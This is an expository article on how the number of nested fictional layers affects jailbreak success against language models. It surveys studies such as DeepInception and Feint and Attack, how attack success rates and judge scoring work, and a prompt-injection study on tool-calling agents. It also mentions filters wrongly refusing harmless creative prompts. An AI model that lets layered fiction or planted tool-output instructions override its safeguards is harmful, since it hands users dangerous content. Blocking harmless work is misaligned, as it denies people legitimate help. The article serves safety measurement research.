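# How the number of nested fictional layers affects refusal and values in language models

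## Fictional frames, nesting depth and how refusal is scored

A large language model is a program that generates text, and its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as one for help with making a poison or breaking into a bank account. A user can put such a request inside a story, game, role-play or simulation, which is called a fictional frame. One frame can contain another, as when a character in a novel tells a story, and the nesting depth of a request is the number of frames around it. Since 2023 researchers have used fictional frames to test how consistently models refuse, and a few have varied the number of frames. As frames are added, refusal might weaken steadily, weaken and then level off, or weaken and then recover. The result depends a good deal on what the experimenter counts as a layer and as a refusal.

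### Why models refuse, and why fiction is a hard case

Refusals usually depend on weighing harm against benefit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its published guidelines that Claude should consider how probable, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether the information is freely available anyway. Claude should also treat its reply as a policy and imagine a thousand different people sending the same message. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the harm they could do is small. Anthropic does not regard refusal as automatically safe, since an unhelpful answer also has downsides.

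Fiction doesn't fit easily into this scheme. Crime novels contain murders, and novelists want their villains to sound competent. Anthropic's guidelines list creative writing as a difficult case because it can have great value, but some people will use it "as a shield" for content they want for other reasons. The guidelines count refusing to engage with clear fiction as a fault. They also tell Claude to break character when someone uses role-play as a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out a response the model would otherwise refuse. A fictional frame is therefore real evidence about what a user wants, but it is also very easy to fake.

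Honest users sometimes need a fictional frame to get a harmless request answered. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts because a safety filter misclassified them as cyberattack material. OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. The testers got past some refusals by trying again, but for others they had to add a statement that the content was fictitious, which is the same statement an attacker would add.

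### The depth scale

A request for a bread recipe shows how the scale works. A direct request has depth 0.

| Depth | Request | Who explains the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "How do I bake a plain white loaf?" | The model, to the user |
| 1 | "Write a story in which a baker teaches her apprentice to bake a plain white loaf." | A baker in a story |
| 2 | "Write a story about a novelist. Include the page of her novel on which a baker teaches an apprentice to bake a plain white loaf." | A baker in a novel in a story |
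| 3 | "Write a story about a theatre company. In its new play, a novelist reads out the page on which a baker teaches an apprentice to bake a plain white loaf." | A baker in a novel in a play in a story |

A bread recipe can stay the same at every nesting depth. Each added frame puts the speaker one step further from the person at the keyboard, but a reader could still copy the recipe out of the story and bake the loaf. Fictional framing creates a safety problem because instructions that would work outside a story also work when a character recites them.

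Papers use "layer" and "depth" for nesting and for at least three other things: sequential scenes, sub-requests and conversation turns. A story in which a baker mixes dough in the morning, shapes it at noon and bakes it at night has three scenes, all at depth 1. A game with ten levels played one after another also has depth 1. A user can split a request into separate questions about the proportions of flour and water, the rising time and the oven temperature, without using any fiction. Anthropic's guidelines discuss this kind of splitting as a problem in its own right, where each piece of a harmful task looks innocuous. A conversation can run for twenty messages, each pressing a little further, and stay at depth 0 or any other constant depth.

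One prompt can do several of these things at once, and when it does, counting its layers doesn't show which of them mattered. Experiments on scenes, split requests and long conversations are still relevant to nesting, because all of them spread a request out and make it less conspicuous. But the evidence is indirect, since none of these techniques necessarily adds fictional layers between the user and the speaker.

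A second ambiguity is whether depth means the number of layers the experimenter requests or the number the model writes. A model asked for five nested stories may write only two, with three ordinary scenes in sequence inside the second. Or it may write a heading for each layer while the same characters keep talking in the same room. It may also run out of space. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested a nested science-fiction prompt that called for five layers, and they ran two of their three models with a context of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which the prompt and story had to share. Five is the requested depth in that experiment, and to find the written depth, someone has to read the replies, mark where each frame opens, and note which frame contains the requested content.

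The main result is probably better plotted against requested depth, because the experimenter controls it. Written depth depends on the model and the request. If a model reaches the fifth frame only when the request is easy, sorting replies by written depth compares easy requests at depth 5 with hard ones at depth 2. Clinical trials have the same problem when patients stop taking their pills. Researchers often compare patients by assigned treatment and report separately how many took it. An experiment on nesting could likewise compare replies by requested depth and report written depth separately.

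### What else changes when a layer is added

If a model refuses a request at depth 1 and fulfils it at depth 4, the extra frames might be the reason, but so might several other things that changed along with them.

Adding fictional layers makes the prompt longer and probably adds characters. In *DeepInception*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared single-layer with multi-layer fiction. Their prompt had separate settings for the number of layers and the number of characters, and they described both as controls on the complexity of the story. Each new frame also adds subtasks, since it needs a setting, a cast and a reason for the inner story to exist, so the sensitive request becomes a smaller share of the work. The request may also move from the first line of the prompt to the middle or end. The task gets harder too, because the model has to keep, say, four stories apart. This could change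 the result in either direction, since a struggling model might not notice that the request is harmful, or might never answer it.

The most useful control is a harmless story of equal length at depth 1. In the bread example, the story of the baker and her apprentice would gain paragraphs about the weather, the rent and a difficult customer until the prompt is as long as the depth 4 version, with the same number of characters and the request in the same place. If refusal falls just as far with the padded story, nesting did not cause the fall. Four sequential scenes at depth 1 would test whether the number of subtasks matters. To test the effect of position, the experimenter would move the request around while keeping depth constant. Using, say, two, four and eight characters at each depth can separate the effect of characters from the effect of layers.

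Difficulty is hard to control for, because no padding will make a simple story as hard to keep track of as a nested one. An experimenter can use the harmless request to measure its effect, by asking for the bread recipe at every depth and checking whether the result would still produce bread. If the recipe has lost its yeast by depth 6, then a drop in harmful content at that depth is weak evidence that the model has started refusing again. For the same reason, it helps to separate retention, the share of replies that still address the original request, from conditional compliance, the share of those replies that fulfil it.

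Other areas of safety testing already use matched designs of this kind. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) groups its prompts in sets that hold the underlying task approximately fixed and vary the user's intent, with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of each. A depth experiment could build its sets the same way, varying depth instead of intent. The match would still be approximate, because each added frame also adds at least a few words and one more situation. An experimenter can reduce these confounds but not eliminate all of them.

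### Attack success rate

The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = number of unsafe responses ÷ number of all responses

*HAUNTATTACK* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model, a language model that scores another model's responses, to give every response a risk score from 0 to 10. Responses that score 6 or more count as unsafe. If 30 out of 200 responses are unsafe, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15%.

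Other papers keep the name and change the unit. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the number of all conversations. Nguyen and colleagues count goals, the harmful requests in their test set, and a goal counts as a success if any one of up to K responses passes the scorer. The difference can be very large. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

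1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ninety independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the model hasn't become any weaker.

Sampling more responses raises the measured success rate even when the number of fictional layers stays the same. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the five-layer science-fiction prompt had an attack success rate of 32% with one response per goal and 66% with five. Repetition also affects direct requests. When fifty undisguised harmful requests were each put to Llama 2-7B a hundred times, a judge model found at least one harmful response for half of them, whereas a single attempt at each had produced none. A nested prompt given five attempts should therefore be compared with a direct request given five attempts. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect of the fiction is due to the repeated attempts.

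*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared. It treats each ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability and sets two conditions. First, the two probabilities must be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. Second, each ASR must be a valid measurement of its probability. For nesting, the first condition requires the same requests, number of attempts and model settings at every depth. The second depends largely on the scorer, which is where studies of fiction are most likely to fall short.

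### From refusal phrases to judge models

The cheapest way to score a response is to search it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count every response without one as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, describes the method as inexpensive, fully reproducible and only a weak proxy for compliance. It can misjudge fiction in particular, because characters may use these phrases in dialogue. If the scorer searches the whole text, it can count a complete answer as a refusal because an apprentice in the story says "I'm sorry" about a burnt loaf.

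More often, keyword scoring makes the opposite error and counts a reply as a successful attack when it contains nothing harmful. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and found an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0% by keyword and 2.7% by judge model. When they read Vicuna's 50 final responses, 31 were just the request translated back into English, because the model had treated translation as the task. A nested story can similarly contain neither a refusal nor harmful content, for example when a character promises to explain everything and the scene ends before the explanation.

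Some harmless non-refusals are an intended result of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training at OpenAI that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits. Instead of flatly refusing, the model redirects the user safely or gives a partial answer that nobody could act on. A scorer that looks for refusal keywords would count many of those answers as successful attacks.

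A model can refuse without using a refusal phrase. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,200 responses from sixteen models into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each response by what it delivered rather than what it announced, because models often declare a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse. A model can also reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one without saying so. They found that 17% of responses complied fully and 4% partially, and in another 2% a safety filter stopped the reply before the user received any text. Scoring by delivery suits fiction well, because a model that writes all three frames of a story but has the baker shut the book before the sensitive page has refused the request, even though it continued the story.

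Judge models try to measure delivery directly. Some give one overall verdict, harmful or not. Others follow a rubric, and the best known of these is StrongREJECT, which first asks whether the response is a refusal and then rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s for specificity and c for convincingness, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

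A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a response that doesn't refuse but is as vague and unconvincing as possible. A response with middling ratings of 3 for both specificity and convincingness scores exactly 0.5, so a study that requires more than 0.5 would count it as a failed attack. If one of the ratings were 4 instead, the response would score 0.625 and count as a success.

Graded scores like this one hold more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but they are easy to misread. Some papers report a harmfulness score as a percentage of the maximum, so on a scale from 1 to 5 a complete refusal appears as 20% and zero is impossible. An average of 40%, which is not the same as an ASR of 40%, could mean that every response scored 2, or that a quarter scored 5 and the rest were refusals, which is much more worrying.

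Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two datasets. One contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, including nested fiction, and excludes explicit refusals. Human labelers judged only 73 of the 330 successful, so counting every non-refusal as a success would overstate the number of successful attacks more than fourfold. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the responses it marked as successful were failures according to those labels. StrongREJECT reached 93.0% agreement. JADES, which breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one, reached 95.2%. These results call for some caution because each dataset came from a team that had also built one of the six judges, though JADES had the highest agreement on the other team's dataset as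 well as its own.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. JailbreakRadar, another of the six, counts indirect, incomplete or fictionalised content as progress towards the harmful goal, while a stricter judge would require a complete and usable answer. The choice between these definitions could determine how a nested story is scored.

In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the ASR of the five-layer prompt depended on the scorer. Across three small open models, it was between 48% and 78% by keyword, between 30% and 50% by a judge model with the StrongREJECT instructions, and zero on all three by a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers. The difference is clearest for Vicuna, which answered some direct requests even without the story. The nested story raised its ASR from 30% to 78% by keyword, but only from 24% to 32% by judge model.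 That smaller rise is four requests out of fifty, and the team did not repeat the full experiment to see how much such figures vary between runs. The classifier's zero is no more trustworthy than the keyword figure, since the classifier may be poor at recognising harmful content in a narrative. The team had no human labels for the individual responses, so there is no way to tell which scorer was right.

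The scorer's accuracy may also change with depth, which would distort comparisons across depths. Suppose half of all responses are harmful at every depth, and a judge model catches 90% of the harmful ones at depth 1 but only 60% at depth 5, where it has to read through four more frames to find them. The measured ASR would drop from 45% to 30%, so refusal would appear to recover even though the rate of harmful responses had not changed. *Breaking the Assumptions* has three people independently check a subset of the judge's labels and settles their disagreements by majority vote. A study of nesting would need to include responses from every depth in that subset and calculate a separate error rate for each depth.

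## From one layer to ten on Llama-2

In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the number of layers from one to ten on Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. The attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply between one layer and three, levelled off, and then declined towards the end of the range, so adding layers didn't steadily weaken refusal on this model. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 at IJCAI, an international AI conference.

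The text of the paper describes the shape of the curve but doesn't give the ASR at each depth, the number of requests behind each point, or any error bars. These omissions matter more for the decline than for the rise. Suppose the true ASR were 60% at every depth from three to ten, and each point came from a fresh sample of 50 requests. Chance alone would put the highest and lowest of those eight points about 20 percentage points apart on average. Using the same requests at every depth would probably shrink the gap, but a dip at one or two depths would still be weak evidence of a decline. A steady fall across five depths would be much harder to explain by chance.

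The early rise is more believable, partly because Llama-2-7B refuses direct requests so reliably. Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of zero for direct requests and 30%, as scored by a judge model, for the five-layer story. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval around 30% is wide, roughly 19% to 44%, but well above zero.

### Nested tasks are not always nested stories

The layers in this experiment are nested tasks, which need not be stories. For example, a harmless prompt might ask the model to proofread a letter in which someone asks for a summary of a cookbook page on how to bake a loaf. This prompt nests three tasks but has no fictional frame, so its depth is 0 on the scale used for stories.

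The difference between nested tasks and nested stories could matter on Llama-2. In *DeepInception*, Li and colleagues tried three versions of their nested prompt on this model, one that varied only the scene, one that varied only the layers, and one that combined the two. The combined version produced the most harmful responses. If a story adds something that layers alone do not, the curve for nested tasks may rise less than the curve for nested stories, or turn at a different point. The one-to-ten result is the closest available to a full depth curve for fiction, but it comes from a related experiment rather than a direct test of nested stories.

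### The same attack at 69% and 28%

Pu and colleagues also tested DeepInception's nested prompt on Llama-2-7B. The prompt's attack success rate (ASR) was 0.69 by one of their scoring methods and 0.28 by a GPT-4o judge. The model and the attack were the same, so a reader who saw only one figure could conclude that the prompt usually works or that it usually fails. Other studies of the same prompt on the same model add to the variation.

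| Study | Scorer | Result for DeepInception on Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | One scoring method | ASR of 69% |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-4o judge | ASR of 28% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal keywords | ASR of 48% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 judge | ASR of 30% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Classifier trained on human preferences | ASR of 0% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 judge | Average harmfulness of 42.8% of the maximum |

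The 42.8% in the last row is an average score as a percentage of the maximum, not an ASR. On the scale from 1 to 5, it equals 2.14, which is 28.5% of the way from a complete refusal to the most harmful response. The estimates from all three judge models are therefore near 30%, under slightly different definitions of success. Some of this agreement is probably luck, since the studies used different judges and sampling procedures. Even so, 30% seems a better guess than 69% for how often the nested prompt gets a harmful answer from this model.

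The 41-point gap between scorers probably changes as layers are added. A constant gap would affect only the height of the one-to-ten curve, but a changing gap would also affect its shape. More complicated prompts probably produce more replies that are neither refusals nor harmful answers, so a lenient scorer might show a plateau where a strict judge shows a decline. The gap at a single prompt is already large enough to hide a moderate turn in the curve.

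### Attention on sensitive words

Pu and colleagues tried to explain why attacks succeed by examining the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces a new one. Reading these weights requires access to the model's internals, which is one reason to study an open model such as Llama-2-7B. The model has 32 processing layers, each with 32 separate sets of attention weights. These layers are part of its architecture and are unrelated to layers of tasks or stories.

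Consider one set of weights over a prompt of n tokens, and call the weight on token i aᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. One measure in the paper is the attention that falls on sensitive words, meaning words such as "poison" that mark a request as harmful. The simplest version of such a measure adds up their weights:

attention on sensitive words = Σ aᵢ, over the sensitive words only

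A full version also has to combine the many sets of weights inside the model. The other measure is the entropy of attention over the whole prompt, which describes how widely the attention is spread. The standard formula is

H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ, over all n tokens

If four tokens each receive a quarter of the attention, the entropy is 2 bits. If one token receives 97% and the other three receive 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. The maximum for n tokens is log₂ n bits, when every token receives the same weight.

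The paper proposes that harmless tasks act as the feint in its title, drawing attention away from the sensitive words and making the model less likely to refuse. To support this, it compares attention on sensitive words with attack success rate across attack methods, including DeepInception. The comparison is useful, but attack methods differ in many ways besides where they direct attention.

Length is the most obvious of these. If attention is spread evenly over a 20-token prompt, four sensitive words of one token each receive 20% of it. In a 400-token prompt, the same four words receive 1%, whether the rest is nested tasks or unrelated text. Entropy also rises with length, by 1 bit each time an evenly attended prompt doubles. If dispersed attention is what weakens refusal, a single-layer story padded to the same length should work nearly as well as a nested one.

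It is also unclear whether low attention to the sensitive words causes the model to comply. A model can pay little attention to a word while writing its answer because it processed the word earlier, or because it has already begun to comply. An experimenter could test the causal claim more directly by increasing the model's attention to the sensitive words without changing the prompt, then checking whether refusal returns.

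### The entropy argument predicts a steady rise

The attack's measured success rate eventually falls as tasks are added. This contradicts the argument about depth, which holds that each added task raises the total entropy of attention and that higher entropy helps the attack, so a prompt with ten tasks should succeed more often than one with three.

A calculation shows how much of the curve the argument can explain. If the model divides its attention equally among k tasks and spreads it equally widely within each, total entropy is the entropy of a single task plus log₂ k.

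| Number of tasks | Entropy added since the first task | Share of attention on the innermost task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 100% |
| 2 | 1.00 bits | 50% |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 33% |
| 5 | 2.32 bits | 20% |
| 10 | 3.32 bits | 10% |

Under these assumptions, the second task adds a full bit of entropy and the tenth adds only 0.15. The innermost task's share of attention drops by 67 percentage points between one task and three, and by only 23 more between three and ten. Dispersion might well explain a sharp rise followed by a plateau. But entropy keeps rising and the innermost task's share keeps falling as tasks are added, so the curve can't fall if higher entropy always helps.

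Adding tasks doesn't necessarily raise entropy either. Attention weights add up to 1, so a new task takes attention from the old ones, and that attention may fall on only a few words. If a prompt has an entropy of 5 bits, and a new task takes half of the attention and splits it evenly between two new words, total entropy falls to 4 bits even though the prompt is longer. Measuring entropy at each of the ten depths could show whether this happens in practice.

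Those measurements would also help interpret the decline. If entropy peaked at the same depth as ASR and then fell, the second step of the argument would still hold, but the first would be wrong. If entropy kept rising while ASR fell, higher entropy would no longer predict a more successful attack, and the second step would hold only up to a limit.

Pu and colleagues attribute the decline to noise from the extra layers. This is plausible, since a small model following ten nested tasks has to handle a lot of material unrelated to the request, which probably interferes with the answer at least sometimes. But adding this explanation to the entropy argument creates a problem, because the same harmless material is then said to raise ASR at first by drawing attention away from the sensitive words, and to lower it later by adding noise. That account fits the curve, but it would fit a peak at two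 layers or at eight just as well.

The noise explanation can't make predictions without a measure of noise that doesn't depend on ASR. One test would be to pad a three-task prompt to the length of the ten-task version. If the padding weakens the attack as much as the extra tasks do, it is reasonable to call the cause noise. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something about keeping track of ten tasks. Neither result would show whether the model had started refusing again or had lost track of the request.

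Li and colleagues' account of nested stories handles a decline more naturally. They treat a successful attack as two events, in which the model first writes the surrounding story and then writes the harmful content given that story. The probability of both is a product:

P(story and harmful content) = P(story) × P(harmful content, given the story)

They argue that a suitable story makes the second factor large even when the model would almost never answer a direct request. In partial support, they found that Llama-2 assigned a higher probability to harmful text after a nested story than after a direct request. They did not use the product of the two factors to explain what happens at great depth, but it could account for ASR rising and then falling. The second factor might keep rising as layers are added while the first falls, because a ten-layer story is harder to write than a three-layer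 one. ASR would then peak at the depth where the fall in the first factor begins to outweigh the rise in the second. This remains only a possible explanation until someone measures both factors at every depth.

### Three layers here and five layers in DeepInception

In DeepInception's own layer experiment, harmfulness rose from one layer to five, whereas Pu and colleagues' curve levels off at three. The two results aren't directly comparable, because DeepInception used an average harmfulness score from a GPT-4 judge and Pu and colleagues used ASR.

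Suppose that at three layers half of all responses score 4 out of 5 and the other half are refusals that score 1. The average is 2.5, or 50% of the maximum. At five layers the refusals are unchanged but the harmful responses score 5, so the average rises to 3, or 60% of the maximum. A study that counts every score of 4 or more as a success would report an ASR of 50% at both depths. The same model would appear to get worse up to five layers when measured by average score, but to level off at three when measured by ASR.

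The layers also differ in kind. DeepInception asks for scenes created by characters inside other scenes, whereas the one-to-ten experiment nests tasks, and five scenes may place quite different demands on a model than five tasks. Five may not be a peak, either. Li and colleagues give one to five as the range over which more layers helped, and they mention that a model assigned too many can forget the original target, so at six layers harmfulness might have kept rising or begun to fall. Both studies show a rise over the first few layers and some sign of trouble when there are too many, but they don't support a claim that three or five is the most dangerous number.

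A brief search in October 2026 found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary nesting depth, although a longer search might find some. Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, which is newer than Llama-2. The five-layer prompt had an ASR of 50% on it by judge model, compared with zero for direct requests. Testing a single depth can show that nested fiction still works on that model, but not whether three layers would have worked as well or ten would have worked less well.

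## Whether refusal recovers at greater depth or the model loses the request

A fall in the attack success rate (ASR) at high depth, like the one on Llama-2 near the end of the range of one to ten layers, could have at least two causes. The model may recognise the harmful request again and refuse it, or it may lose track of the request among the layers and write a harmless story. ASR falls in both cases because neither response is harmful.

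The difference matters most for newer models. A model that still recognises harmful requests at depth 10 has a safeguard that better training might strengthen. If the model instead loses track of the request, it avoids complying only because it can't follow that many layers, and a successor that can keep ten stories apart would lose that protection.

### Retention and conditional compliance

Separating the two causes means sorting responses into those that fulfil the request, those that refuse it and those that lose it. Fulfilled and refused requests both count towards retention, and only fulfilled ones towards conditional compliance. At depth d:

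ASR(d) = retention(d) × conditional compliance(d)

By definition, a model can't fulfil a request it has lost. Conditional compliance falls if refusal recovers at greater depth, whereas retention falls if the model loses the request.

The numbers in this table are invented, with 100 responses at each depth.

| Depth | Fulfilled | Refused | Lost | Retention | Conditional compliance | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
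| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 44 | 36 | 20 | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | 18 | 12 | 70 | 30% | 60% | 18% |

ASR, in the last column, rises, levels off and then falls, roughly as it did on Llama-2. But conditional compliance never drops, and the number of refusals falls at every step, reaching its lowest at depth 10. The fall in ASR therefore doesn't show that the model had become cautious again.

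An ASR of 18% at depth 10 could also occur if the model retained 90 requests, fulfilled 18 of them and refused the other 72. Conditional compliance would then be 20%, down from 50% at depth 3, and refusal really would have recovered. Running more trials wouldn't distinguish these cases, because ASR is the same in both.

Conditional compliance can mislead too, if the model loses some kinds of request more often than others. Suppose half of the requests are mild and half are severe, and that at every depth the model fulfils 80% of the mild requests it retains and 20% of the severe requests it retains. If it retains every request, conditional compliance is 50%. If it retains 80% of the mild requests and only 20% of the severe ones, conditional compliance rises to 68%, even though the model is no more likely to fulfil a retained request of either kind. Reporting mild and severe requests separately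 would avoid this problem.

Harmless stories are the hardest to classify, because a refusal the model doesn't state can look the same as a failure to keep track of the request. If the baker in a nested story closes her recipe book before reading from it, the model may have refused to write the recipe, or it may have lost track of the request to include one.

An experimenter can use harmless requests to estimate roughly how many of these stories are refusals. Say that at depth 8 a model includes the bread recipe in 90% of its stories, but visibly fulfils or refuses a harmful request in only 60%. If it loses harmful requests as often as harmless ones, it lost the harmful request in 10% of the stories and quietly refused it in the other 30%. This works only if the two requests are about equally hard to keep track of. The experimenter could also ask the model afterwards what its story was supposed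 to explain. A correct answer would be some evidence against forgetting, although the model might have worked it out by rereading the prompt.

### Real counts from an agent's tool calls

Real counts from an experiment unrelated to fiction can be split in a similar way. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools such as a calendar or a file search. The output of one tool contained a planted instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for, such as sending data to an outsider. Depth here means that tool's position in the sequence, so at depth 3 the instruction arrives with the output of the third tool. The tool calls follow one another, so they are more like sequential scenes than stories inside stories.

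The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 20 tasks at each depth. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a tool call the agent made, so the result didn't depend on a judge model's reading of a long text. Without a planted instruction, the agent never took the harmful action.

| Depth | Encountered the instruction | Followed it | Resisted it | Resistance after an encounter | ASR |
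|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 | 6 | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 | 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 3 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 | 5 | 71% | 10% |
| 4 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Here, the encounter rate corresponds to retention, and the share of encountered instructions that the agent followed corresponds to conditional compliance. At depth 1 the product is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60. The comparison with fiction is loose because a nested request is in the prompt from the start, whereas these agents often finished before encountering the planted instruction. In one task, the agent was asked which meetings the user had that week, and it checked the calendar and answered without making the second call.

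An appendix to the paper attributes the decline in ASR almost entirely to the falling encounter rate. This fits the step from depth 1 to depth 2. From depth 2 to depth 3, however, the number of encounters stayed at seven, and ASR halved because the agent followed two instructions instead of four. Over both steps together, the declines in encounters and in compliance with the instructions encountered mattered about equally. ASR at depth 3 was 10%. It would have been 23% if the agent had still followed 67% of the instructions it encountered, and 26% if it had still encountered 90% of the instructions.

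The rise in resistance from 33% to 100% is based on very few cases at the greatest depths. At depth 4 the agent encountered the instruction four times and never followed it, which is compatible with a true rate of following it of up to about 50%. At depth 5 the agent encountered it only once. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent could reach these depths only by making calls that the task didn't require.

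Depths 1 and 3 are a fairer comparison, with resistance in 6 of 18 encounters at depth 1 and 5 of 7 at depth 3. If depth made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Pooling depths 3 to 5 gives resistance in 10 of 12 encounters, which is much harder to explain by chance. But the pool includes the unneeded calls and probably counts some tasks more than once, so the pooled result is suggestive at best.

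The percentages are also based on different sets of tasks. Nearly all tasks count toward the figure for depth 1, but only those in which the agent kept working count toward the figure for depth 3. Rashidi suggests that the earlier, ordinary tool outputs give the agent a settled context in which a late instruction seems irrelevant, but lists this selection of tasks as an alternative explanation. One proposed test is to add neutral tool outputs before the instruction, much like padding a single-layer story to the length of a nested one.

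Resistance doesn't always mean refusal either. An agent might recognise the planted instruction as illegitimate, or it might ignore an order to forward data because forwarding has nothing to do with summarising a calendar. The experiment counted how many tools the agent called, which can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a model that writes a harmless nested story may have refused the harmful request or lost track of it.

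The split also helps interpret a result of zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, followed no planted instructions at any depth. At depth 1, it called no tools in 9 of the 20 trials and at least one tool in the other 11. The paper predicts that Haiku's ASR would approach GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use tools in every task. The 11 trials with tool calls suggest otherwise, since a true rate much above 25% would probably have produced at least one success. However, the nine trials without tool calls included all four data-deletion tasks, so the prediction could still be right for that kind of task.

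### Models that lose the request

Two other kinds of layered task show how often models lose a request. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested stacked encodings in *Three Minds, One Legend*. Models recovered the request about equally often with one to three layers but less often with more, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered only about half of the requests at six layers. Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal narrative tasks in *The Plot Twist*. At the highest difficulty, over 95% of Janus-Pro's failures were errors in identifying the request, while over 90% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's were safe responses.

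Janus-Pro is a real case of the pattern in the invented table. As the tasks became harder, it identified the request less often but remained very likely to comply when it did. But BAGEL, also an open model, mostly gave safe responses when the attack failed, and errors made up about 44% of failures across all four models. A fall in ASR on one model is therefore weak evidence of why ASR falls on another.

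The direct evidence that models lose the request in nested fiction is anecdotal. Li and colleagues illustrate their remark about forgotten targets with sample dialogues, but their main text doesn't report how often this happened or at what depth it became common. The dialogues are evidence that nested stories can cause forgetting, but a few such examples could come from a model that forgot only one request in a hundred. Their harmfulness scores don't show how often models forgot the request, because a refusal and a harmless story would probably both score near the bottom of the scale.

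### Jailbreaks can also lower answer quality

There is a third possibility, in which the model keeps the request and tries to fulfil it but writes a poor answer. A strict scorer would then record a failed attack, and conditional compliance would seem to fall even though the model was just as willing to help. Separating willingness from quality adds another factor:

ASR(d) = retention(d) × willingness(d) × quality(d)

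Here willingness is the share of retained requests that the model tries to fulfil, and quality is the share of those attempts that are good enough to count.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. In both of the experiments they ran to isolate this effect, rewriting prompts as jailbreaks significantly reduced the model's ability to respond to them.

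Their comparison with human ratings supports the same conclusion. Five people rated responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a complete success overstated the average harmfulness by 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the rubric. The refusal-phrase method's ranking of the jailbreaks also had a moderate negative correlation with the human ranking (−0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is an exact reversal), so the jailbreaks that most often avoided a refusal phrase tended to produce less useful answers. With only 17 jailbreaks this could partly be chance, but it is what one would expect if complicated prompts suppress refusal and also make the answers worse.

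These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the loss in capability has shrunk since then. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% at its maximum thinking effort. For each jailbreak, the team took the best result from ten ways of asking the questions, so these are the losses a persistent attacker would face. A user who tried once might well see larger losses.

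Fictional framing seems to degrade a model's answers less than many other jailbreak techniques. Most of the 28 jailbreaks used encodings, but nine relied on other techniques, such as role-play. The representative role-play and prompt-injection jailbreaks reduced performance far less on Sonnet 4 than on Haiku 4.5, and from Sonnet 4 onwards the average loss stayed below 10%. This suggests that a fictional frame alone does little harm to a capable model's answers, but the experiment didn't vary nesting depth, so it doesn't show what happens with ten frames.

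Among the nine jailbreaks without encodings, those that added more text to the prompt tended to lower accuracy more (rank correlation 0.72). Each added fictional layer also lengthens the prompt, so a ten-layer story might produce worse answers than a three-layer one. But the nine jailbreaks differ in many ways besides length, so we can't infer from them how much one more layer would lower accuracy.

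Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In preliminary tests on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without the usual refusals performed 40% worse on average when jailbroken. Requests that need many steps of reasoning may therefore start to fail with fewer fictional layers than requests for a single fact. If a depth experiment mixed the two, its curve could bend down partly because the model had started failing the harder requests.

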